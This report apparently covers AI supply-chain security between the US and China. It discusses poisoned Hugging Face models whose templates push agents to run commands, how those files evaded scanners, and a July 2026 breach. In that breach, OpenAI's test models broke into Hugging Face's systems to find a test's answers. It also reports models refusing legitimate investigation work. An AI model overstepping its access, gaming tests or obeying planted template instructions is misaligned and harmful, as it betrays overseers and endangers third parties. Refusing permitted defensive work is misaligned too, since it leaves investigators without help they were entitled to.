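By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads, 1,946 of Mir2k's models and 482 of timdedid's. Düzgün's headline counts each download as a victim, although the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of infected computers was probably much lower still, because loading one of the files did nothing by itself. Copies of Mir2k's models from before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that would release it, and timdedid's trick worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands.

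Reports on the takedown seem to disagree because they describe different days. All five repositories were online when Düzgün published on 27 November. By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, Faisal reports, and the download count had reached 2,807. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed the removal on 29 November by querying the hub's API. ThreatRoundup's 2 December article described the models as online, but it was repeating Düzgün's information from 27 November.

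On 29 November, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Hugging Face could not remove this copy or those already on users' computers.

Four of the five repositories had Alibaba's Qwen in their names. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI release seem to have chosen names in a similar way. Of six related repositories that The Hacker News lists, four used the names of Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM, all Chinese model families. Attackers presumably pick these names because so many people download Chinese models. When Hugging Face takes down such a fake, it protects users everywhere and the reputation of a Chinese laboratory, which can't remove the repository itself.

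### What the hub's own scanners miss

Düzgün's count of five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million understates the malware on the hub, because it covers only GGUF models with poisoned templates or hidden programs. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another kind of malware, in a repository from March that posed as a Qwen model. The repository contained no weights, only a small pickle file that connected the victim's computer to a server in Singapore, from which the attacker could send it commands. The file stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When it was discovered, every scanner on the hub had either reported no problem or not yet finished.

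Hugging Face uses several scanners. It runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository, and Cisco announced that it would provide an improved version of the engine. The hub also displays results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. Code in a model file often has an innocent purpose, so JFrog's scanner tries to work out whether it is harmful, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. VirusTotal, which compares files with a large malware database, continuously checks more than 2.2 million public repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. The hub warns users when a scanner flags a file as unsafe.

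The November attackers got past all of this, perhaps partly because their files were too large to scan. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that every file is scanned, but KIberblick, citing the company's documentation in November, gives an upper limit of 2 GB. Mir2k's more popular model has nine billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, a common choice for home computers, it would take up about 4.5 GB, and a scanner with that limit would miss it.

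Larger limits would catch only some of these attacks. Antivirus programs mostly look for known patterns, and Mir2k compressed the trojan in one of the models so that none remained. A poisoned template may contain only ordinary English or French, so to recognise it as an attack, a scanner has to work out what the text would make a model do.

Hugging Face must also decide which models to allow. All five malicious repositories offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which have had their safety training removed. Such models are not malicious in themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 of them on the hub in July and found that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones online. A different owner could set different rules, and Chinese laboratories would have no say in them.

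### Reaching the hub from China

Hugging Face has been banned in China since 2023. Some users there reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), but a mirror is easier. The best-known mirror, hf-mirror, describes itself as a public-interest project. Once a developer changes one setting, Hugging Face's standard tools send their requests to the mirror. Developers in China can use ModelScope without a VPN or a mirror.

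A mirror adds another party that users have to trust. When a developer downloads directly from Hugging Face, an encrypted connection protects the file from tampering in transit. With a mirror, the encrypted connection ends at the mirror, whose operator could swap the file and report a hash that matches the replacement. The developer would notice only by checking the file against a hash from another source, such as the laboratory's own website. Users who download login-restricted models through a mirror also send it an access token, which a dishonest operator could keep. There is no public evidence that hf-mirror has abused its position.

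Chinese users who download models through the mirror's command-line route also don't see the warnings on Hugging Face's web pages, but neither do Americans who download from the command line. There is probably a bigger difference in how removals affect the two groups. If Hugging Face disables a repository, a mirror that keeps its own copies may keep serving them, as Chinese mirrors of PyPI did with deleted packages. ModelScope has to decide for itself whether to remove a model, and the surviving copy on Ollama shows how easily a model can remain available after one hub removes it.

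ModelScope may be the safer choice for an official Chinese model, because the laboratory that made it uploads the files directly. That advantage doesn't apply to the many versions that strangers have altered or converted. A stranger can upload the same bad file to both hubs, and each company will have to find it separately unless one alerts the other.

### The breach of July 2026

Even a user who downloads directly from the hub depends on Hugging Face to protect its servers. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents moved through the company's internal systems. They began with a malicious dataset that used a bundled script and a template to run code on Hugging Face's data-processing machines. A malicious model can attack a user's computer in much the same way.

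Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents collected credentials for its cloud services and got into several internal clusters. They also reached some internal datasets (five, according to SmarterX). The company found no evidence that the agents altered any public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

This was the most important finding for outside users, because an intruder who could alter public files could have put malware into popular American and Chinese models at once. It is also the hardest to check. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have published one. Developers who had recorded a model's hash before July could confirm that the file was unchanged, but everyone else had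 to rely on the company's investigation and the outside specialists it had brought in.

Hugging Face closed the two routes the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had spread over a weekend, and the company's systems had raised alerts but had not ranked them as urgent or connected them in time. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

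On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The two companies investigated together. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed technical account published on 27 July, and brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders fuller access to its models for security work. OpenAI at first published much less about its own side, and outsiders had no way to make either company publish more. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the 23 printed pages from Hugging Face with the short update OpenAI released a day later.

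To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse about 17,600 recorded actions, too many to read by hand. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Forlini reports, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines so that the attack data and stolen credentials never left the company. It used a build that Nvidia had published on the hub on 25 June (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia had quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory.

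A New York company therefore used a Chinese model, in a version built by an American chipmaker, to study an attack by American AI. The US Commerce Department had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. That listing restricts American exports to the company but doesn't stop Americans from using its models. The Stack called the switch a striking public admission. The switch is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models can help American defenders when American models won't.

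Hugging Face's use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is much weaker evidence that the two countries depend on each other. Nobody in China, including Z.ai, took part in the response. Hugging Face didn't need Z.ai's permission, because the MIT licence lets anyone use the weights, and neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn them once Hugging Face had the files. Another open-weight model might have worked too, and OpenAI's programme gives Hugging Face an American alternative for next time. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes a Chinese report that highlighted GLM-5.2's role, but notes that Hugging Face's staff had already contained the intrusion before they used the model.

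Chinese laboratories probably had more at stake in the response to the breach than Hugging Face had in GLM-5.2, because tampered copies of their popular models would have harmed both the laboratories and their users. Yet the laboratories learned about the breach from a public post, like everyone else.

### What users can and cannot check in CUDA

Users can examine any public file on Hugging Face, as Düzgün did, but most of what they install with CUDA is closed. Nvidia has published the source code of some parts, including NCCL, a library that moves data between chips during training. In 2022 it also began publishing the source of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the core of the operating system. The rest of the driver is closed, as are the firmware, which runs on the chip itself, and cuBLAS and cuDNN, two libraries that do much of the arithmetic for neural networks. Nobody outside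 Nvidia can rebuild the closed libraries from source to check what went into them, and CUDA's licence forbids users to reverse-engineer it.

Researchers can still look for flaws by testing the finished programs. In February 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported nine flaws, none of them severe, in two CUDA tools that developers use to inspect compiled code.

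Wiz found more dangerous flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets software inside containers use the graphics chip. Cloud companies use containers to keep one customer's programs apart from another's. In September 2024 Wiz disclosed that a malicious container image could break out and take over the machine running it, potentially exposing other customers. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, so it released another in February 2025. That July Wiz disclosed another way to escape a container, which took only three lines in the file that defines the container and which Nvidia rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia posts its security updates publicly, so cloud companies in both countries could install the fixes.

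Unlike most of CUDA, the Container Toolkit is open source. Fewer people can examine CUDA's closed parts, so flaws there may go unnoticed for longer. The serious flaws that outsiders found in the toolkit therefore don't mean that the closed parts are safer.

Chinese officials have raised a different concern, that Nvidia might deliberately build remote controls into its chips. The dispute was about the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The US government stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American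 AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia immediately denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, set out the company's reasoning in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that a hidden control would be a permanent weakness that criminals and hostile states could also find and use. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government plan from the 1990s for encryption with built-in official access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because the owner knows about that function and controls it.

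The regulator had some grounds for suspicion. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. But verifying a chip's location is different from switching it off, and a bill that hadn't passed is weak evidence about a chip already on sale. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips, and a public accusation would help with that whether or not it was true.

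Nvidia's denial is plausible, since it would lose customers all over the world if a backdoor were proven. But its customers can't confirm it, because the firmware and drivers they would need to examine are closed. Nvidia also updates these regularly, so a clean result for one version wouldn't cover the next.

A company can show its source code to a suspicious government without publishing it. In 2003, Microsoft agreed to give Chinese officials supervised access to the Windows source code. A similar offer for CUDA would answer only part of the regulator's question. To confirm that the code matches the files Nvidia ships, officials would also have to compile it and compare the results, and this would still leave the chip unchecked.

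## Who governs, staffs and pays for the shared projects

No single company controls PyTorch the way Nvidia controls CUDA. Meta gave up formal control in 2022, when it moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The founding board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, all American companies. Chinese companies now have board seats too, but most of the known funding for securing the shared software still comes from American companies.

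### How the PyTorch Foundation works

Companies join the PyTorch Foundation by paying an annual fee, and those that pay more get more votes. The terms below come from the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which contains the charter as amended in January 2026.

| Tier | Annual fee | Governing board | Technical advisory council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One seat each | One seat each |
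| Gold | $150,000 | One seat per three members | One seat per three members |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One seat per ten members, up to three | None |
| Associate (non-profits only) | Free | One shared seat, if the board allows it | None |

The governing board approves the budget and oversees trademarks, marketing and legal matters. It meets in private and usually decides by simple majority, with one vote per representative. The technical advisory council also includes people from the foundation's main projects. It coordinates work between the projects and advises the board on which ones need resources.

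Neither body decides what goes into PyTorch's code. The charter bars the board from technical management, including setting the rules for contributions and choosing most maintainers. PyTorch has its own technical hierarchy, in which each module, or part of the code, has maintainers who review and approve changes to it. Core maintainers oversee the whole project, and a lead core maintainer settles whatever the others can't. Engineers can contribute whether or not their employer belongs to the PyTorch Foundation.

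The board's one power over the maintainers is that it can remove or replace the lead if at least four-fifths of its members agree. In April 2026, the list of maintainers that PyTorch has published since 2019 still showed Soumith Chintala as lead. By June, a new list showed Alban Desmaison in the post. There is no sign that the board forced the change.

Under this division, a company can't buy the right to add code, so an attacker would gain more from one maintainer's account than from a board seat.

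### Chinese members and maintainers

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2023 at the top tier, then called Premier and now Platinum. The foundation gave a board seat to Fred Li, who runs Huawei's open-source work on computing (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). Alibaba Cloud followed in May 2026. According to the foundation, Alibaba Cloud sent Junhua Wang, a vice president, to the board and Tao Ma, an engineer whose team works on operating systems and compilers, to the technical council. On 8 September, at a conference in Shanghai, the Linux Foundation presented Alibaba Cloud again, along with two newer members, the chip designer Cambricon (Platinum) and Ant Group (Gold).

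If Huawei has kept its tier, Chinese companies now hold three Platinum seats on the board and three on the technical council. At list prices, the four companies pay a combined $1.2 million a year. The three Platinum members can't win a vote alone, but they might be able to block the removal of a lead maintainer, which requires a four-fifths majority. Their three votes would be enough on a board of 14 or fewer members, but on a larger board they would need at least one ally.

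The Linux Foundation counts more than 250 contributing organisations in China. This figure measures how widespread participation is but not how much each organisation does, so a company that has corrected only one line may count as much as Huawei.

Chinese engineers also have some say over PyTorch's code. PyTorch (2026) lists Jiawei Li as the only maintainer of the module that lets PyTorch work with chips it has no built-in support for. At a PyTorch event in China, a Huawei engineer of the same name described working on this kind of chip support (Li, 2025, in *PyTorch in Production*), so they are almost certainly the same person. If so, a Huawei employee reviews and approves code that American users install. The list doesn't include employers, so it's hard to tell how many other maintainers work for Chinese companies.

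### Which of this work is security work

Most of the work that Chinese members describe has little to do with security. The Linux Foundation's announcement says that Cambricon is "hardening PyTorch's device-agnostic foundation", which in context means making PyTorch work better on more kinds of chips, not protecting it against tampering. Alibaba Cloud promised to contribute its experience with compilers, stability and support for different chips. Ant Group's talks in Shanghai did concern security, but they were about running AI agents safely and didn't cover flaws in PyTorch.

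The work of individual engineers is better evidence. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) describes a serious flaw in PyTorch that Ji'an Zhou and Li'shuo Song, two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found and reported to its maintainers. The flaw was in a restricted loading mode that was meant to protect against malicious pickle files and that PyTorch's documentation called safe. This mode also accepted TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. By combining several weaknesses in TorchScript, Zhou and Song could make a model file run commands on the computer that loaded it, so developers who had followed PyTorch's safety advice were still exposed.

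PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, credits Zhou with the discovery.

Zhou later found a second way to bypass the restricted mode, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p*. The loader didn't properly check some instructions in a pickle file, or whether the amount of data matched the amount declared in the file. An attacker could use either gap to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) dates the report to 27 January 2026, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and gives 2.10.0 as the first safe version. Because restricted loading was the default by then, the flaw affected many people who had never changed a setting.

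Zhou's discoveries are strong evidence that an engineer at a Chinese company does valuable security work on the shared framework, but weaker evidence that Alibaba has a policy of paying for such work. Zhou has also found flaws in products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, so he may choose his own targets.

Chinese companies have also joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a part of the Linux Foundation that develops security tools and guidance. Huawei joined at the highest tier and Alibaba Cloud at General level, where fees now run from $5,000 to $50,000 a year, according to FOSS Force (2026). OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names Jinguo Cui, Huawei's head of open-source security, as a board member. Huawei's 2025 fees presumably helped pay for OpenSSF's work.

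By 1 November 2026, however, OpenSSF's board page listed nobody from a Chinese company. Huawei may have left, moved to a cheaper tier or been choosing a new representative. It was still a top-tier member of the Linux Foundation. That membership costs $500,000 a year, but the fee supports many activities besides security.

### Who pays for security

Two engineers do much of the security work at the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI. Mike Fiedler is responsible for the safety of PyPI, and Seth Larson works on the security of Python more broadly. Both helped LiteLLM's developers recover from the attack in March 2026.

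American companies paid to create both posts. PyPI (2023) announced that AWS would provide $144,000 over one year, partly to create Fiedler's job. OpenSSF had earlier committed $400,000 through its Alpha-Omega project, including money for the job Larson later took. Alpha-Omega now supports both jobs, according to PyPI. Alpha-Omega's backers are Anthropic, AWS, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million.

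These are the main recent grants:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million, announced March 2026 | Helping maintainers to handle reports and fix flaws |
| Alpha-Omega | 14 important open-source projects | $5.8 million in 2025 | Security audits and other improvements |
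| Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | Security of Python and PyPI |
| OpenSSF | 14 of its own technical initiatives | $663,248 in 2025 | Audits, software development, mentoring and documentation |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body | Python Software Foundation | €86,000 | Testing how Python unpacks archives, and safer account recovery on PyPI |

Adding these amounts together could count some money twice, because Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF pass on money they receive from companies. The seven donors in the first row represent five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company. None of the donors named in the table is Chinese.

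The Linux Foundation (2026) gave as its reason for the $12.5 million the flood of security reports that AI tools now produce, which maintainers don't have time to check. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. Someone still has to work out which reports are right and write the fixes.

Government money has been less dependable. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation (PSF) turned down a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to improve the security of Python's package system. The terms would have required the PSF to promise not to run any programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The grant was worth more than a quarter of the PSF's annual budget (Willison, 2025, *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*). Anthropic later gave the PSF the same amount, according to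 *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI* (It's FOSS).

The Sovereign Tech Agency's €86,000 grant, described in daily.dev's *Sovereign Tech Agency and PSF Security Partnership*, is small by comparison. The agency also paid Trail of Bits to carry out the second outside audit of PyPI's code. Fiedler could quickly fix the problems it found because Alpha-Omega was paying for his time (PyPI (2026)). German taxpayers and American technology companies therefore paid to make PyPI safer for its users, including Chinese developers.

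### Weakest links and best shots

Security is hard to fund partly because the shared software is a public good. Nobody can keep others from benefiting from a fix, and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. How much damage this waiting does depends on the task, and a distinction in the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* helps explain why.

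With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest part, however high the rest is. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects everybody.

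Suppose an American and a Chinese company use the same software, which depends on 20 packages. Protecting one package's release process costs $50,000 a year, and an attacker needs to get into only one of the 20. Reliably protecting all 20 is worth $600,000 a year to the American company and $500,000 a year to the Chinese one. Suppose also that PyTorch has a flaw that costs $200,000 to find and fix, and that the fix is worth $600,000 to the American company and $500,000 to the Chinese one.

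| Task | Cost | Value to the American company | Value to the Chinese company | Would either pay alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw in PyTorch | $200,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Protect 19 packages | $950,000 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Protect all 20 packages | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | No |

Either company would gain by fixing the flaw alone, and the other would then get the fix for free. Each may wait for the other to act, but one of them will probably fix it if the danger is serious. Protecting all 20 packages would cost $1 million, which is more than either company would gain. Together they would gain $1.1 million, so the work is worth doing only if they share the cost.

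The example understates the value of protecting 19 packages out of 20, because attackers don't always find the unprotected one. But they do look for weak links, as the attack on LiteLLM through Trivy showed.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. A landowner who neglects the sea wall gets flooded too, so everyone has a reason to do their part, whereas with a best-shot good most people can leave the work to someone else. This reasoning holds when the people responsible for each link have similar amounts to lose and the means to do the work, which is often not the case in open source. A volunteer may maintain a package that large companies depend on and do the work of protecting it, yet receive almost none of the benefit.

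One rich contributor can therefore do some security tasks for everybody:

- **Finding and fixing flaws.** Zhou's discoveries needed only one capable researcher, and PyTorch's maintainers had to write each fix only once.
- **Auditing shared services.** One audit of PyPI's code benefits everyone who installs packages from it.
- **Building safer tools.** Developers everywhere can use Hugging Face's safetensors format.

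Money spent on one package does not secure a neglected package elsewhere in the same program. Many separate people have to protect publishing credentials, check build pipelines and install fixes. Even a fix that one team can write for everyone helps only those who install it.

The available money is small for tasks of that kind. Alpha-Omega's $5.8 million averaged about $414,000 for each of the 14 projects it supported in 2025. The same money would provide less than $12 each if it were spread evenly across the 500,000 projects whose importance to other software is estimated by an OpenSSF tool. Alpha-Omega is probably right to concentrate on the most important projects, but attackers can still enter through the others.

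A package registry can set security rules for every publisher at once. Since the start of 2024, PyPI, the Python package registry, has required anyone who publishes packages to use two-factor authentication, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. This let PyPI's small staff improve the security of hundreds of thousands of packages without paying each maintainer. The rule doesn't stop a thief who has already copied an upload token, but money for PyPI's staff probably still protects more users per dollar than grants to individual packages.

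### Why sanctioned companies can take part

Huawei has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, and Cambricon since 2022. American companies need a licence to send either of them goods, software or technology that the US Export Administration Regulations cover. But the regulations generally exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further, though encryption software has some additional rules.

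PyTorch's source code meets this test. An American engineer who publishes an improvement on GitHub doesn't normally need a licence, even though Huawei's engineers will read and use it. Because the list restricts exports, the Linux Foundation can also accept Huawei's code and fees, just as Hugging Face could use Z.ai's model.

Other American companies seem comfortable with this arrangement. In February 2026 Huawei and the computer maker Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation group that develops open standards for AI agents and includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. tech360.tv's *Huawei Joins OpenAI, Google in AI Standards Alliance* mentions that some experts worry sanctions could discourage American companies from joining standards bodies that include Huawei. That didn't happen here, where the American companies were among the founders and Huawei joined later.

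The exclusion does not cover unpublished designs or private technical advice, so an American engineer who gave either to Huawei could need a licence, depending on the subject. Open-source projects therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to discuss their work in public.

Blocking sanctions go much further than the Entity List because they prohibit almost all dealings with a company, including services. They can lead to people being removed from a project even when its code remains public. In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, citing "various compliance requirements". James Bottomley, another kernel developer, later explained that the restriction applied to people whose employers were on the US Treasury's list of blocked companies, were owned by a company on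 that list or were subject to another Treasury sanctions programme.

The removed developers could still download Linux and read its source code, but they lost their official role in reviewing other people's changes. If the Treasury blocked Huawei in the same way, Fred Li would probably lose his board seat and Jiawei Li would probably lose his post as a maintainer. Huawei could keep using PyTorch, but American users would lose the help of engineers who understand how it works on Huawei's chips.

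China may soon have a similar exemption in its own export rules. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and exports through open source would get simplified licensing, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

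Most repairs to PyTorch probably fall outside the 23 technologies. If one were covered, an engineer in Hangzhou might need permission before sharing it, because new code isn't yet public when its author first submits it. The engineer might also need permission to report a flaw, because engineers usually keep such reports secret until a fix is ready.

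## How reports of security flaws cross between the two countries

A report of a security flaw explains how to break software that people are still running, so anyone who reads it early can use it to attack them. Engineers therefore handle most serious flaws by coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, and both keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready, a period called an embargo.

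### From private report to public notice

vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes a typical procedure. The finder fills in a private form on GitHub, which goes to a four-person team. The team checks that the flaw is real, works on a fix with the maintainers, and drafts an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and its effects. It tries to publish the fix and the advisory almost together, because attackers can start work as soon as they see either one.

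Most serious flaws also get a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that people in different companies and countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. The US government pays for the system, but hundreds of organisations can issue numbers, including Huawei and Alibaba.

The first PyTorch flaw that Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud found shows how long these steps can take. It was in the loading mode that was supposed to be safe. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces part of Zhou's report to the maintainers, most of whom worked for American companies. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the two April dates below.

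| Date | Event | Who could know about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Zhou reports it privately | Zhou, some colleagues and PyTorch's maintainers |
| 29 January | PyTorch releases the fix in version 2.6.0 | Also anyone who works it out from the changed code |
| 8 April | GitHub reserves a CVE number | Also GitHub's advisory staff |
| 18 April | The advisory appears | Everyone |

The fix was therefore available for 79 days before most users learned why they needed it. Anyone who had installed 2.6.0 for its new features was already safe. But the repaired code was public throughout, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to the change. An attacker who understood that change in February would have had weeks to target users who didn't yet know they needed to update. The private store that LiteLLM set up for its most severe fixes is meant to reduce this risk.

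Installing a fix is purely defensive, but knowledge of the flaw also helps attackers until their targets update. A government that gets this knowledge early can warn its own companies, attack another country's, or both.

### China's 48-hour rule

In China, the government is among the first to learn of a security flaw. Since 1 September 2021, companies that provide software or hardware there have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The report must include the affected versions, the technical details and the likely harm, even if no fix exists yet. If maintainers take the common maximum of 90 days to publish a fix, the ministry will have known about the flaw for at least 88 of those days.

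The same regulations allow reports to foreign maintainers. A company that finds a flaw in another supplier's component must tell that supplier immediately. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider of the flawed product. Zhou could therefore lawfully write to PyTorch's maintainers, but probably couldn't lawfully have warned DigitalOcean or another American company that used PyTorch.

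There is no public record of whether Alibaba Cloud also told the ministry about the PyTorch flaw. Alibaba doesn't own PyTorch but sells cloud services that include it, so the two-day rule arguably applied. The company also had good reason to be careful, because the ministry had already punished it once.

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, another Alibaba Cloud engineer, reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the US non-profit that maintains it. An enormous number of Java programs used this library to keep logs, and an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. The flaw became public on 9 December. The ministry learned of it the same day from a different organisation, 13 days after a two-day reporting deadline would have expired. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information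 about threats. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was.

The ministry's complaint was that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told it about the flaw, and the regulations require companies to notify suppliers. The usual summary, that China punished Alibaba for telling Apache first, is therefore slightly misleading. The suspension was mild and came with no fine, but it taught Chinese companies that telling the maintainers isn't enough. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, warned in its 2022 review of Log4j that the requirement to tell the ministry could give the Chinese government early knowledge of serious flaws.

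### Whether the reports feed state hacking

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces what happens to the reports. The ministry shares them with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that runs hacking operations. The study shows that Chinese spies could get the reports, but not that they had used a particular one.

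Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* makes the stronger claim that the rule probably helps explain why Chinese state groups were using more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The number of zero-days that Google attributed to these groups rose from seven in 2022 to 12 in 2023, then fell to five in 2024. These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and traced, so they can't rule out Microsoft's explanation. Chinese groups had also used zero-days before the rule took effect, notably against Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021.

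The best-documented case of a researcher's discovery being used for attacks came before the rule. In November 2018 Qixun Zhao, of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won a prize at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, for a way to take over an iPhone. Before Apple released a fix in January 2019, hackers were using almost the same method against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that US officials had concluded the Chinese government was behind the hacking.

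This precedent makes the suspicion reasonable, and the rule gives Chinese agencies many more flaws to choose from than a contest does. Still, nobody has publicly traced an attack to a report that a company made under the rule.

### How American agencies decide

American agencies also find and buy flaws. They decide whether to reveal them using the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that holds a newly discovered, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). Representatives of other agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. They vote if they can't reach a consensus. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the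 government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but outsiders can hardly check how agencies apply it. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had kept secret after earlier reviews. It didn't reveal how many it was still keeping secret. The charter also exempts some flaws that agencies obtain under confidentiality agreements.

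Keeping a flaw secret can harm both countries. The NSA used one Windows flaw for about five years and warned Microsoft only when it feared that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect unpatched computers in about 150 countries, including many computers at Chinese universities and petrol stations.

The main difference between the two systems is that China's rule makes private companies report flaws to the government, while the American process covers flaws that government agencies already hold. An American who reports a flaw in MindSpore to Huawei should therefore expect the Chinese government to know within two days. A Chinese researcher who reports one to Meta doesn't automatically inform the NSA, although Meta could choose to tell the agency. The US has published a charter that explains when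 its agencies must pass a flaw on to the vendor, and China hasn't published an equivalent.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Some companies outside China now share less because of the rule. Since 2008 Microsoft has run a programme that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before it released fixes. Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, suspected a leak, noting that members of the programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.

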